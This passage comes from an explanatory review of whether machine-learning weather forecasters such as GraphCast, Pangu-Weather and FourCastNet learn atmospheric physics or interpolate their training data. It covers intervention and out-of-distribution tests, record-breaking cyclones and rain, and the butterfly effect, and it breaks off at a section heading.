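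The idea of a new representation comes from Craig, Selz and colleagues (2026), in *The physics of AI weather models*. They treat the hidden state at each node, which is a list of numbers (512 for GraphCast), as the position of a particle in a space with one dimension per number. Each round of processing moves every particle by an amount that depends on where the others are. They hypothesise that the particles move towards the minimum of a "free energy", a single quantity defined by what the network has learned, much as a ball rolls to the bottom of a valley.

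The evidence so far fits this hypothesis but doesn't rule out other explanations. GraphCast and Aurora both make large-scale changes in their early rounds and finer ones later, as the hypothesis predicts. However, Beylich and colleagues point out that most of the atmosphere's variation is at large scales, so training to reduce error should lead a network to deal with those first anyway.

Different networks also organise their hidden states in similar ways. In preliminary results presented in workshop slides, Craig and colleagues measured whether the same pairs of hidden states are similar in two networks. GraphCast and Aurora scored about 0.5 in the winter mid-latitudes and 0.8 in the tropics, while published comparisons of language and vision networks found 0.06 to 0.22. But both weather networks were trained on ERA5, and similar weather inputs may produce similar hidden states in almost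 any network. Applying the measure to two untrained networks would show how much of the agreement comes from the inputs.

Craig and colleagues list as open questions what the coordinates of this space mean and how the free energy depends on them. Without answers, the hypothesis provides no quantity to compare with measurements of the real atmosphere.

### Correspondence, use and computation

A researcher can claim that a feature inside a network matches a physical quantity (correspondence), that the network relies on the feature (use), or that the network follows particular steps from input to forecast (computation). For example, a researcher might propose that a direction in GraphCast's hidden state represents the north–south slope of the 500-hectopascal surface.

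To test correspondence, the researcher compares the feature's activation with the slope calculated from ERA5, on dates not used to find the feature. Physics helps by defining the slope exactly, but it also creates a difficulty, because the west wind in the middle latitudes is nearly proportional to the slope. *Learning more physically realistic dynamics in machine-learning based weather forecasting with latent-space constraints* (2025) found that the wind in ERA5 closely matched the geostrophic wind over the region it studied. A feature that matches the slope there will match the wind almost as well, so the researcher can't tell from the comparison which of them the feature represents. To distinguish them, the researcher would have to look where the wind is not nearly proportional to the slope, such as in sharply curved flow or near the equator.

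To test whether the network uses a feature, the researcher changes the feature and reruns the forecast. The law gives the size of the expected wind change as well as its direction. If the forecast slope steepens by 60 metres over 500 kilometres, the forecast west wind should strengthen by about 16 metres per second at 30 degrees north, 11 at 45 degrees and 9 at 60 degrees. An arbitrary disturbance would be unlikely to produce all three values. Even so, matching them would show only that the feature affects the forecast and that the result is balanced. The layers after the change might restore balance after almost any disturbance, a possibility that MacMillan and Ouellette raise about their own intervention on a cyclone feature. The relation between slope and wind would then be in those later layers, and the feature would only trigger it.

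Understanding a network's computation requires much more than checking it against known physics. In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (2024), the philosophers of science Kästner and Crook argue that researchers should explain networks as biologists explain organisms, by finding the working parts, establishing what each one does and showing how they produce the behaviour together. Their main example is a group of curve detectors in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. Chris Olah and colleagues traced the connections back through five layers and about 50,000 parameters, and found that simple edge filters feed line detectors, which feed the curve detectors.

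Olah's team then used artificial images that varied the fill and colour of the curves to rule out a rival explanation, that the detectors responded to a few particular curved objects and not to curves in general. Finally, one of them built a curve detector with the same structure by setting the weights by hand, and it responded to images much as the original did. Kästner and Crook regard this as a severe test that the explanation would very probably have failed if it were false.

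To run a comparable test for geostrophic balance, researchers would build a small circuit by hand that takes height slopes and latitude and returns a correction to the wind. They would then swap it for the part of GraphCast that supposedly does this job, and the forecasts should stay the same. Physics would make the circuit easier to design, since the formula gives the right output for every input. But the formula would not show that GraphCast works the same way, because different procedures can give the same output. Researchers would still have to trace the connections, as Olah's team did. MacMillan and Ouellette describe their cyclone feature as a building block for such an analysis.

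Climate scientists have faced a similar problem with their own programs, which are too large for anyone to follow in full. O'Loughlin and colleagues distinguish three kinds of understanding. Instrumental understanding is knowing how well a model performs. Statistical understanding is making sense of how its outputs depend on its inputs. For example, CW3E, a research centre in San Diego, describes a study that calculated how a network's 36-hour forecast of the winds in Cyclone Xynthia depended on each part of the starting state. Component-level understanding is being able to identify the part of a model that causes a success or failure.

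Their examples show how much the last kind can achieve. In the 1990s, several climate models implied that the southern oceans carried heat partly in the wrong direction. Gleckler and colleagues suspected the models' clouds, replaced the simulated effect of clouds on radiation with observed values, and got the right direction. More recently, the climate model CESM2 became unstable when scientists used it to simulate the last ice age. The problem disappeared when they restored an older version of the formulas for cloud droplets and ice, and they found the error in the new version.

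These scientists knew what each component was for, because people had written it. In a learned forecaster the components have to be discovered first, and an intervention showing that the network uses a feature is a step towards this. Even knowing the components doesn't fully explain a model's behavior. O'Loughlin and colleagues note that parts of a climate model interact in ways that are hard to disentangle, and that scientists struggle to explain how models produce the Madden–Julian oscillation, a large pattern of tropical storms that moves slowly eastward. Experts lack a complete account of climate models they wrote themselves, so it would be unreasonable to expect one for GraphCast.

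Developers can also build a known component into a network. O'Loughlin and colleagues describe work by Tom Beucler's group, which trained networks to imitate convection on a simulated ocean-covered planet. One network had extra layers that forced its output to conserve energy and water, and another did not. The unconstrained network was more accurate in the climate it had trained on, although it heavily violated the conservation laws. The constrained network did better in a climate 4 °C warmer. The unconstrained network had apparently learned a method that was accurate only in familiar conditions.

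### Physics in the training data

Beucler's unconstrained network broke physical laws, which showed that it did not contain them. A more serious problem for the fourth premise is that a network can obey these laws without containing them. A network that learns to imitate ERA5's nearly balanced fields will produce nearly balanced fields itself, just as someone can copy out correct sums without being able to add.

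The mathematics makes this easier than it might seem. The geostrophic formula is linear, which means that an average of balanced states is itself balanced. Take two past situations at 45 degrees north, one with a 60-metre slope and a wind of 11.4 metres per second, the other with 120 metres and 22.8. Their average is a 90-metre slope and a wind of 17.1 metres per second, exactly what the formula requires. The mass equation behaves in the same way, and the hydrostatic relation very nearly does. A network that did nothing but average past weather would therefore pass all three checks. (Gradient wind balance, which applies around cyclones, includes the square of the wind speed, so averaging does not preserve it exactly.)

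Averaging can even make a forecast look more physically balanced than the data. Kasteleyn and colleagues found that GraphCast's 12-hour forecasts were closer to hydrostatic balance than ERA5, and its ten-day forecasts were closer still. They attribute this to smoothing, which leaves the forecasts artificially balanced. Beylich and colleagues found that short forecasts from GraphCast and Aurora were slightly closer to geostrophic balance than ERA5 at most heights. Most of the difference disappeared when they smoothed ERA5 to the same level of detail.

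For this reason, Kasteleyn and colleagues score a network by how closely its departures from the balances match those in ERA5, and describe this as testing whether networks preserve "the physics implicit in their training data". This test is useful to a forecaster who wants realistic weather maps, but it does not show whether a network contains a law or has learned to imitate data that obey one.

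Failing a check is more informative than passing one. Bonavita (2023), in *On some limitations of data-driven weather forecasting models*, found that Pangu-Weather's winds and heights became less consistent with each other as the forecast went on. In Kasteleyn and colleagues' tests, Pangu-Weather's geostrophic error exceeded ERA5's by 1 metre per second after 12 hours and by 1.8 after ten days. For FuXi, another learned forecaster, the excess reached 29 metres per second. Whatever these networks learned about the balance between winds and heights was too weak to keep their long forecasts consistent.

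### Tests that copying cannot pass

As a control, MacMillan and Ouellette trained a sparse autoencoder on the hidden states of a GraphCast whose parameters were still random. Many of its features rose and fell with the day and the season, as they did in the trained network, because the input weather data have these cycles. A daily cycle is therefore no evidence that the network learned anything from training. In a comparison by eye of the 20 most active features from each network, those from the trained network looked much more like weather patterns, while those from the random one mostly marked regions of the globe. This comparison can't refute the objection about training data by itself, because a network that had learned only to interpolate would also look different from a random one.

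Interventions are a stronger test because they can create combinations absent from the training data. If changing one feature alters heights and winds together, in the right proportion and at latitudes where that pattern never occurs, averaging past cases is a poor explanation for the result. Researchers still have to rule out the possibility that later layers restored the balance between heights and winds. They could make equally large changes in unrelated directions and check whether the forecast returns to balance after those too.

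The third approach is to give the network an input that breaks the usual relations. Diggikar and colleagues let four learned forecasters run freely for 30 days, by which time their weather no longer resembled the real weather. Then, every six hours for another 30 days, the researchers replaced only the temperatures with the correct ones from a reanalysis. This gave each network correct temperatures alongside wrong heights and winds, a combination that no reanalysis contains. If a network linked these quantities as the atmosphere does, the new temperatures should correct the thickness of the layers, then the slopes of the pressure surfaces, and finally the winds.

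The corrections spread in three of the networks. Errors in the west–east wind, averaged over all heights, fell by 42% in Prithvi WxC, 39% in Aurora and 18% in FourCastNet V2, compared with runs that received no corrections. GraphCast did worst. At 500 hectopascals, its wind errors fell by about 15% at 40 and 60 degrees north but grew in the tropics, and its height errors more than doubled at 14 degrees north. Diggikar and colleagues got these GraphCast results after they had stopped correcting the 11 highest levels. When they corrected all 37 levels, GraphCast produced winds of nearly 1,900 metres per second near the South Pole.

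A network that merely carried its existing winds forward could not have passed this test, so the three successes answer the simplest form of the objection. But because the temperatures came from the kind of data each network had trained on, a network could still have passed by learning which winds usually accompany which temperature patterns, without learning the balances that connect them. GraphCast's failure is also ambiguous, because Diggikar and colleagues could not establish its cause. A network that links temperature and wind correctly in ordinary weather might still fail when someone overwrites its input every six hours.

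Aurora's result in the tropics is the hardest to judge because experts have not settled what the correct response there is. Its wind errors at 500 hectopascals fell by 52% at 2 degrees north and by only 33% at 60 degrees north, even though geostrophic balance does not hold near the equator. Diggikar and colleagues think this confirms what Charney found in 1969. But the more detailed NASA model gave a much weaker response near the equator, and tropical winds in ERA5 depend more on ECMWF's model than winds in well-observed regions do.

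## Tests of whether networks respond as the atmosphere does

Diggikar and colleagues tested their networks by choosing an input, running the forecast and comparing the response with theory, without looking inside the networks. Other researchers have used the same approach on weather that has never occurred, such as a hurricane in completely dry air, where a network that only interpolates should usually fail.

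### Disturbing an average atmosphere

Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, introduced this approach with four experiments on Pangu-Weather. They started from the average weather of a season, which is smoother than any single day in the training data. The network would normally turn this average into something else, so they subtracted that change at every step:

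new state = N(current state) − [N(average) − average] + added heating

Here N is the network's forecast from the state in brackets. Without a disturbance the formula returns the average, so any change in the weather must come from what the researchers added. In every experiment, the effects spread outwards from the source. The researchers had expected a local disturbance to affect the whole globe at once, because nothing in the training prevents it, although signals in real air travel at limited speeds.

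One experiment tested Pangu-Weather by heating the tropical air around Indonesia by up to 0.1 °C a day. According to Matsuno and Gill's theory, steady heating at the equator draws in low-level winds and creates a pair of rotating circulations, one in each hemisphere, at the western end of the heated region. The heating also sends planetary waves, which are chains of high and low pressure thousands of kilometres long, into the middle latitudes. Pangu-Weather produced both the tropical circulation and the planetary waves. After 20 days, the waves had changed the height at which the pressure is 500 hectopascals by more than 100 metres in places. They were larger in the winter hemisphere, where the average winds guide such waves better.

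To simulate a winter storm, Hakim and Masanam placed a trough, a dip in the 500-hectopascal surface, over the western end of the North Pacific storm track. A surface storm should form east of the trough, and new troughs and ridges should appear downstream faster than the original trough moves. Both happened, and by the fourth day the disturbance had reached western North America. Small storms resembling polar lows, which form when cold air crosses warmer water, also appeared behind the main storm. When the researchers repeated the experiment with average summer weather, the storms were much weaker and no polar lows appeared.

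The researchers also added weak areas of low pressure, or seeds, to the late-summer tropical Atlantic. A seed is thought to need a minimum strength to become a hurricane, and it needs water vapour, whose condensation supplies the heat. In the network's forecasts, only seeds deeper than about 5 hectopascals strengthened, and they did so quickly. A strong seed that had grown into a hurricane in moist air decayed rapidly once the researchers set the humidity to zero.

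The hardest experiment put pressure and wind out of balance. Hakim and Masanam lowered the 500-hectopascal surface by 100 metres around a point at 40 degrees north and changed nothing else. Air should accelerate towards the low, and the Coriolis force should turn it to the right until it flows around the low instead of into it. After one hour the network had winds of about 5 metres per second blowing inwards. Rough arithmetic gives a similar figure: if the steepest part of the slope was about 100 metres in 900 kilometres, the air would gain

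9.81 × 100 ÷ 900,000 × 3,600 ≈ 4 metres per second

in an hour. After three hours the winds had reached 10 metres per second and begun to turn, and after six they ran almost parallel to the height contours. Hakim and Masanam estimate that a quarter-turn at this latitude should take about nine hours. When they put the low on the equator, where the Coriolis force vanishes, the winds blew straight towards its centre and turned much more slowly.

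Some of these results are stronger evidence against interpolation than others. Hakim and Masanam built the trough and the hurricane seeds from the winds, temperatures and humidity that usually accompany low pressure at those places in ERA5, so both resembled real weather and a good interpolator might have handled them. The unbalanced low and the dry hurricane broke the usual relations, so the network's responses to them are better evidence that it had learned something more general, whether the known equations or a new representation of them. But the agreement is mostly qualitative, and the researchers did not run the same experiments in a physics-based model.

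Pangu-Weather also consists of four separately trained networks, which forecast 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours ahead. The winds at one, three and six hours apparently came from three of them, each taking a single step from the same starting state. If so, each network had learned only where the wind ends up after its own interval, and none simulated the turn itself. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* found that small errors grow quickly in the 1-hour network but slowly in the 24-hour one, which lacks the butterfly effect. A test passed by one network is therefore weak evidence about the others.

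### Cyclones stronger than any in the training data

The same equations govern weak and strong cyclones, so a network that had learned them should be able to forecast a storm stronger than any it had trained on. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested this. A "gray swan" is an extreme event that is physically possible but absent from the record. They used FourCastNet, an early forecasting network that takes relatively little compute to train, and prepared five versions of the ERA5 data for 1979 to 2015. They trained five networks on each version, starting from different random parameters, and tested all 25 on the 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023. They defined Category 5 cyclones as storms with a central pressure below 970 hectopascals in ERA5 for at least 12 hours.

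| Training data | What the researchers removed | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Nothing | Fairly good, but somewhat too weak |
| Random | A quarter of the samples, none with strong cyclones | About as good as with full data |
| No strong cyclones | All samples with tropical pressure below 988 hPa, roughly Category 3 and above | Storms barely deepened past 980 hPa, or weakened |
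| No strong western Pacific cyclones | The same, but only for that ocean | Storms strengthened, often well below 970 hPa |
| No strong North Atlantic cyclones | The same, but only for that ocean | Storms strengthened, often well below 970 hPa |

In 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds rose by 140 km/h in 24 hours. The networks trained on full data predicted this rise about a day late, but almost all their forecasts reached Category 5. The networks trained without strong cyclones did much worse. Every one of their forecasts had Lee weakening at first and then recovering slowly, to no more than a moderate Category 3. When the researchers started these networks from storms that were already very strong, their forecasts weakened the storms towards pressures found in the training data.

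The networks that lost a random quarter of their training data did fine, so losing data in general did not cause the failure. The networks that failed had still trained on many middle-latitude storms with pressures below 988 hectopascals, but this did not help. Those storms draw their energy from temperature contrasts between air masses, whereas tropical cyclones draw theirs from condensation, and wind and pressure are related differently in the two.

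The experiment's design may exaggerate the networks' failure. Training needed two further six-hour steps after each sample, so Sun and colleagues also had to remove the 12 hours before any storm crossed the 988-hectopascal line. The remaining storms with pressures just above that line were mostly about to stop strengthening. The networks may have learned that storms stop strengthening there, which is worse than having no information about stronger storms. However, the real record has a milder form of the same bias, because every storm in it stopped strengthening at some point.

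For cyclone intensity, the result is strong evidence against the hypothesis that FourCastNet solves the known equations, and it fits interpolation better. But networks trained without the strong storms of only one ocean forecast that all the tested storms there would intensify. For 3 of 13 western Pacific storms, they did about as well as networks trained on the full data. They must have used what they learned from storms in other oceans, even though their inputs indirectly reveal a storm's location.

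Sun and colleagues also checked gradient wind balance, the relation between pressure and wind around a cyclone:

g × ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV

Here r is the distance from the storm's centre, V is the speed of the wind around it, and the other symbols are those of the geostrophic formula. The left side is the inward pressure force, and the right side is the sum of the centrifugal and Coriolis forces. The Category 5 storms in ERA5 satisfied this relation, but the forecasts did not within about 200 kilometres of the centre. The networks trained on the full data forecast the storms far better than those trained without strong cyclones, but their forecasts were no closer to balance. Their advantage on intensity therefore did not come from following this law more closely.

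One possible reason is how such networks are trained. *Learning more physically realistic dynamics in machine-learning based weather forecasting with latent-space constraints* points out that the usual training score adds up the errors in each variable separately, so it does not measure whether winds and pressures fit together. Blurring could add to the problem, since averaging does not exactly preserve the balance between them.

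Sun and colleagues expect other forecasting networks to share the failure because those networks learn in much the same way, but so far they have run this experiment only on FourCastNet. WeatherNext Cyclones forecasts intensity much better, but this does not show whether it shares the failure, because Alet and colleagues trained it on an archive that includes the strongest past cyclones.

### Learning from similar weather elsewhere

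The partial success across oceans suggested an explanation for a forecast that had looked like extrapolation. In April 2024 a storm flooded Dubai, dropping about 60 millimetres of rain in 12 hours, averaged over a box 100 kilometres wide. The most ERA5 had recorded there between 1979 and 2020 was 33 millimetres. GraphCast and AIFS still forecast more than 50 millimetres five days ahead (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026, *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*). ECMWF's physics-based model also forecast the event well.

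The paper distinguishes two ways a network could do this. In extrapolation, it learns from weaker storms near Dubai and extends the pattern to a stronger one. In translocation, it learns from equally strong storms of the same kind in other places. The training data contained many such storms. The Dubai rain came from a middle-latitude cyclone that drew moist air northwards, and similar cyclones elsewhere had produced up to 126 millimetres in 12 hours.

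To find out which explanation was right, the researchers trained GraphCast further on ten years of altered data. They capped the rainfall in similar storms outside Dubai at 30 millimetres per 12 hours and left Dubai's data unchanged. The cap should have made no difference if GraphCast had extrapolated from local storms, but its forecast for Dubai fell to just over 30 millimetres. It still predicted the storm's winds and pressures correctly, and its global accuracy over 72 test dates in 2024 hardly changed.

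This is good evidence that GraphCast had not learned about Dubai from Dubai alone. That is unsurprising, because GraphCast applies the same small networks at every node of its mesh, so training on a storm over Florida also changes its forecasts for Arabia. But the experiment cannot rule out that GraphCast had learned a general law of rainfall. Such a law would also apply everywhere, and further training on thousands of falsified storms could have overwritten it, because the cap trained the network not to forecast heavy rain rather than just removing examples of it.

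The case against a general law rests more on very heavy rain elsewhere. The five wettest comparable storms between 2020 and 2023 brought 90 to 100 millimetres in 12 hours, but GraphCast's five-day forecasts reached only 30 to 60 millimetres. If it underestimates storms within the range of its training data, it is unlikely to extrapolate beyond it. But blurring accounts for some of the shortfall. FuXi forecast only about 25 millimetres for Dubai five days ahead but 44 millimetres one day ahead, so its five-day failure does not show that it was unable to produce unprecedented rain. Sun and colleagues accept that the networks may be able to extrapolate to some extent.

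Translocation requires more than memorising local weather but less than learning the physical law. Memorising Dubai's weather would have given a network no example above 33 millimetres of rain, while a network that had learned the law could forecast a storm stronger than any on Earth in the training period. GraphCast seems to have learned a relation between winds, moisture and rain that holds wherever storms of that kind occur, but only within the range covered by its training data.

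This also affects how to read the studies of record-breaking weather. The review *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026) notes that an event without precedent in one place may have precedents elsewhere in a global training set. Many of the records in Zhang and colleagues' *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* may therefore have been new only to the places where they occurred.

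Training on storms from other regions helps less when the whole planet moves outside the range of the training data, as it would in a much warmer climate. In the cyclone study, Sun and colleagues cite work by Rackow and colleagues showing that short forecasts remain fairly accurate under climate change. According to *WIND* (2026), which cites the same work, networks started from a warmer atmosphere drift back towards the climate of their training data over longer runs. Real air above an unchanged ocean would also lose the extra heat, so some of this cooling may be realistic, and the speed of the drift matters.

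*AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models that simulate decades of weather from given sea surface temperatures. The models reproduced the climate of 1979 to 2024 about as well as a conventional physics-based model, although some underestimated the warming. Their predictions diverged in conditions outside the training data, so they cannot all be right. Matching the past climate evidently did not determine how a model would respond to a new one.

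### Whether forecasts follow the right paths

Lassen, Thomson and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Dynamical Fidelity Through Predictive Structure in Physical Representations*, look for similar differences in ordinary forecasts. They separate physical consistency, which means obeying known laws and balances, from dynamical fidelity, which means changing over time as the real system does. They cite PhysMetrics.Weather, the framework by Kasteleyn and colleagues, for tests of physical consistency. Each law that a forecast obeys rules out some wrong ways for the weather to develop, but Lassen and colleagues show mathematically that a forecast can obey these laws and still be far from what the weather does. For example, moving today's weather east would preserve the balances but give useless forecasts.

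Their own test concerns the Northern Annular Mode, an index of the large-scale circulation around the Arctic. They selected 772 winter starting times between 1979 and 2025 when the index, measured in the lower stratosphere, was close to zero, and looked for what distinguished later rises from later falls. Experts chose the candidate quantities, such as average winds and the heat and momentum that planetary waves carry. Each possible precursor summarised one of these quantities over a region and a period of up to 30 days before the start. A computer search of 7,875 precursors found 283 that reliably separated rises from falls across winters. Adding a second precursor to each of these gave 672 reliable combinations.

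The researchers then ran three learned forecasters from the same starting times. FengWu had the smallest errors in temperature and wind at every lead time. But its error for the average path of the index over days six to ten was 0.15 standard deviations, compared with 0.09 for Pangu-Weather and 0.17 for GraphCast. In cases where the index fell sharply, FengWu had the largest error of the three, 0.33.

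Pangu-Weather led despite doing worse than GraphCast on some of the conservation tests. Kasteleyn and colleagues found that, over ten days, Pangu-Weather lost atmospheric water at 0.27% a day relative to ERA5, while GraphCast gained 0.18% a day. The same networks can therefore rank differently on accuracy, obedience to physical laws and realistic development over time.

Lassen and colleagues warn that their 672 relationships are not mechanisms, because a precursor can predict a change without causing it. A network may also miss a relationship because it never receives the earlier weather on which the precursor depends. Most of the winters fall within the networks' training period, so the study does not test the networks on unfamiliar weather. The results do not favour any of the three hypotheses about how networks forecast, but they show that networks trained on the same kind of data can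 learn different dynamics.

### From behaviour to mechanism

Behavioural tests can support some claims about what information a network uses. Removing the water vapour from a hurricane seed in Pangu-Weather's input changed its forecast from a growing storm to a decaying one, so its forecast of that storm depends on humidity. The experiment does not show whether the network has a feature for moist air around a storm, or in which layer humidity begins to affect the pressure.

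Sensitivity to an input can also be hard to interpret. Sun and colleagues calculated how small changes in the starting weather at each point on the globe would affect GraphCast's six-hour rain forecast for Dubai. The forecast depended mainly on nearby weather, but also slightly on weather as far away as the eastern Pacific. Sound travels only about 6,500 kilometres in six hours, so no physical influence could reach Dubai from there in time. GraphCast may be using distant weather as a statistical clue, or the dependence may be a by-product of its mesh. Either way, this part of the forecast is not a step-by-step solution of the equations.

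Ordinary tests can also miss large differences between networks. In the cyclone experiment, the networks trained with and without strong storms were about equally accurate on global weather, weak cyclones and even the tracks of Category 5 storms. Sun and colleagues knew which test would reveal the difference because they had removed the strong storms from the training data themselves.

The experiments suggest that these networks combine methods, perhaps following something like the known equations for the large-scale flow and interpolating the rest. They did well on waves, storm tracks and the turning of the wind, which depend on large-scale motion that the training data represent directly. They failed mostly on the peak strength of cyclones and rain, which depend on processes too small for the data to resolve. In one forecast after the rainfall cap, GraphCast got the circulation over Dubai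 right but the rain wrong.

Whether a network is interpolating depends on whether one measures distance from the training data in the weather itself or in the network's hidden states. The 2024 Dubai storm was far outside the range of Dubai's own weather in the training data. But Sun and colleagues speculate that GraphCast's hidden states for it may lie close to those for similar storms elsewhere, which would mean the network was interpolating. Researchers could check this by comparing the hidden states for the Dubai storm with those for storms of the same kind over Florida and those for ordinary rain over Arabia.

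## Whether accuracy and physical fidelity pull apart

A network that forecasts better may not have come closer to the laws of the atmosphere, although in physics-based forecasting more complete physics has usually meant better forecasts. The strongest evidence for this concerns the growth of small errors. Small errors grow differently in the best learned forecasters than in physics-based models, yet the learned forecasters still perform well, and one group of researchers argues that the difference helps them do so.

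### The butterfly effect in the strict sense

In everyday use, the butterfly effect means that a tiny disturbance can eventually change the weather far away. Every chaotic system has this property. If errors double once a day, whatever their size, then halving the error in the starting state always adds one more day of useful forecast, and good enough measurements could extend forecasts as far ahead as anyone liked.

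Meteorologists also use the term in a stricter sense, for systems in which smaller errors grow faster. Each halving of the starting error then extends the forecast by less than the one before. If the first halving extended it by a day, the second by half a day, the third by a quarter, and so on, the total gain could never exceed two days. In 1969 Edward Lorenz used a simplified model of turbulence to show that small-scale errors might spread to larger scales so quickly that even the largest weather patterns become unpredictable after about two weeks.

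*Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2026) describes how tiny errors spread in detailed simulations. They grow fastest in thunderstorms and other places where condensation releases heat. Within 6 to 12 hours, two almost identical simulations have unrelated clouds. Waves and outflow from the cloud tops carry the differences outwards, and the winds adjust towards geostrophic balance. From then on the differences double about once a day. The starting errors in today's forecasts are large enough to go straight to this last stage. They would have to shrink to about a tenth of their present size before growth from small scales took over.

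Nobody can run the real atmosphere twice from almost the same state, so the evidence for this sequence comes from theory and simulation. The studies below therefore compare networks with physics-based models, not with observations.

### How networks respond to tiny errors

In *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2023) ran Pangu-Weather from several almost identical starting states. The forecasts diverged far too slowly. If this behavior were realistic, better measurements could extend forecasts without limit. When the starting states differed by as much as today's measurement uncertainty, the network's results roughly agreed with those of physics-based models.

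The 2026 study compared six learned forecasters with ICON, a German physics-based model run at grid spacings from 2.5 to 80 kilometres. The six were Pangu-Weather, Aurora, GraphCast, FourCastNet, GenCast and NeuralGCM. NeuralGCM is a hybrid in which a physics-based core computes the large-scale flow and a network replaces the formulas for clouds and other small-scale processes. Each system made five forecasts from 26 June 2021, with starting states that differed by 0.1% of the usual uncertainty. In ICON's 2.5-kilometre version, the variance of the winds across the five forecasts grew about 100,000-fold in 12 hours.

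Pangu-Weather and Aurora showed no such growth. The other four showed some, but Selz and Craig attribute it to numerical noise. The graphics processors that usually run these networks round numbers coarsely, and the rounding can disturb a forecast more than the tiny differences under study. On an ordinary processor, the fast growth disappeared in FourCastNet and NeuralGCM, and GraphCast's spread fell by a factor of about five. Selz and Craig could not run GenCast this way. Blurred output can't explain the networks' failure, because the 80-kilometre version of ICON was about as smooth as most of them and still showed the fast growth.

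GraphCast's results show that matching numbers is not enough to establish that a network has learned the butterfly effect. On a graphics processor, its forecasts reached a limit of about 15 days however small the starting error, close to ICON's 12 to 13 days. But early error growth in GraphCast was scattered evenly over the map and came mainly from rotating winds, whereas in ICON it follows the rain and comes mainly from winds that spread apart or converge.

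Networks that produce ensembles might do better, since their designers train them to represent uncertainty. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) compares GenCast, FourCastNet 3 and ensemble versions of AIFS and NeuralGCM with ECMWF's ensemble, using the same starting date. In all four networks, the errors moved to larger scales over five days, as they should. The paper also concludes that the networks struggle to reproduce the rapid early error growth at small scales, but the evidence for this comes mainly from NeuralGCM. At a scale of about 400 kilometres, NeuralGCM's forecasts began with less than a tenth of the spread in ECMWF's ensemble and did not catch up. The other three had about as much spread as ECMWF's ensemble from their first output, so they could not show fast growth.

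The same study looked at how kinetic energy shifted between scales. In ECMWF's ensemble, energy at small scales fell over four and a half days while energy at the largest scales rose, the direction theory predicts for large-scale flow. NeuralGCM also lost small-scale energy. FourCastNet 3 showed little consistent change at small scales, and GenCast and AIFS gained energy there, although all three contained realistic amounts of energy at each scale. The comparison is indirect because friction can also remove small-scale energy.

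The networks' failure to reproduce the butterfly effect does not appear to harm current forecasts. *AI meets its match* (Sidik, 2023) explains that measurement errors are still so large that the effect is negligible beside them. Selz and Craig agree, but add that small-scale errors may matter more in rare situations such as heavy thunderstorms over North America. A network can therefore be accurate today while missing something basic about how the atmosphere works. Whether this omission makes it more accurate is a separate question.

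### Forecasting the past

In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Pedram Hassanzadeh and colleagues argue that a network can forecast accurately without being faithful to the physics. They first tested forecasting backwards, a task at which physics-based models fail. They trained two networks of the same design on ERA5, one to predict the weather 24 hours later and the other to predict it 24 hours earlier. To reach further in time, they fed each network's output back into it. They scored the forecasts by the correlation between predicted and actual departures from the normal weather for the date, where 1 is perfect and forecasters conventionally count anything above 0.6 as useful. For the height of the 500-hectopascal surface, the forward forecasts stayed useful for 9.1 days and the backward ones for 6.5.

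The backward result is surprising because friction and mixing erase detail, and the equations cannot restore it. The spread of heat is the simplest example. A ripple in temperature shrinks according to

size after time t = starting size × e^(−κk²t)

where κ measures how fast heat spreads and k is larger for finer ripples. Running time backwards changes the minus sign to a plus, so the ripple grows, and a ripple half as long grows at four times the rate. Rounding errors in the finest detail soon swamp everything else. Chaos adds to the problem. Even in Lorenz's three-variable model from 1963, errors grow about 16 times faster backwards than forwards.

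The backward network therefore can't be solving the known equations in reverse. Hassanzadeh and colleagues think it estimates which earlier large-scale weather is most compatible with the present weather. This is feasible because the training data contain only realistic states and omit the fine scales at which the reversed equations blow up first. The forward range was still 1.53 times the backward range in the tropics, compared with 1.35 times in the northern middle latitudes and 1.39 times in the southern. The larger gap in the tropics fits the physics, since heat release and mixing make tropical weather harder to reverse.

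The backward experiment shows that training on this kind of data can produce useful predictions in a case where solving the equations cannot. The result might also suggest that forecasting networks resemble a person who has learned to continue a video in either direction without knowing any physics. Hassanzadeh and colleagues consider this comparison but don't accept it for networks in general, partly because Pangu-Weather responded realistically to artificial disturbances in experiments. The forward and backward networks are also separate, so the success of one reveals little about how the other works.

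### A small system with complete data

No dataset contains every variable of the real atmosphere. To find out what happens when nothing is missing, the researchers turned to the two-scale Lorenz 96 system, a set of equations small enough to record in full. It has eight slow variables, X, which stand for the large-scale flow. Each X has 32 fast variables, Y, which stand for small processes such as clouds. With the settings used in the study, the equations are

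dXᵢ/dt = Xᵢ₋₁(Xᵢ₊₁ − Xᵢ₋₂) − Xᵢ + 20 − (sum of the 32 Y's belonging to Xᵢ)

dYⱼ/dt = −100 Yⱼ₊₁(Yⱼ₊₂ − Yⱼ₋₁) − 10 Yⱼ + Xᵢ

The subscripts number the variables around a ring. The product terms pass energy between neighbours, the number 20 is a steady supply of energy, and −Xᵢ and −10 Yⱼ act like friction. The last term in each line links the slow and fast variables.

The researchers trained networks of the same design on either the slow variables alone or all 264 variables. Each network advanced the system by 1, 5 or 10 solver steps at a time. Ten steps are about six hours under the usual conversion, which treats one time unit in the equations as five days of weather. The network that used only the slow variables and ten-step jumps was the closest equivalent of a learned weather forecaster.

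The growth rates that they measured for very small errors convert to the following doubling times:

| System | Growth rate of errors in X, per time unit | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Full equations | 21.9 | 3.8 hours |
| Network with all variables, 1-step jumps | 26.8 | 3.1 hours |
| Network with slow variables only, 1-step jumps | 3.05 | 27 hours |
| Network with slow variables only, 10-step jumps | 2.81 | 30 hours |

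The network trained on complete data behaved much more like the real system. The smaller its errors were, the faster they grew, and its backward counterpart blew up, as the reversed equations do. But its errors in forecasting the slow variables were about seven times as large as those of the network trained only on slow variables sampled every ten steps.

### Why leaving out small scales could help

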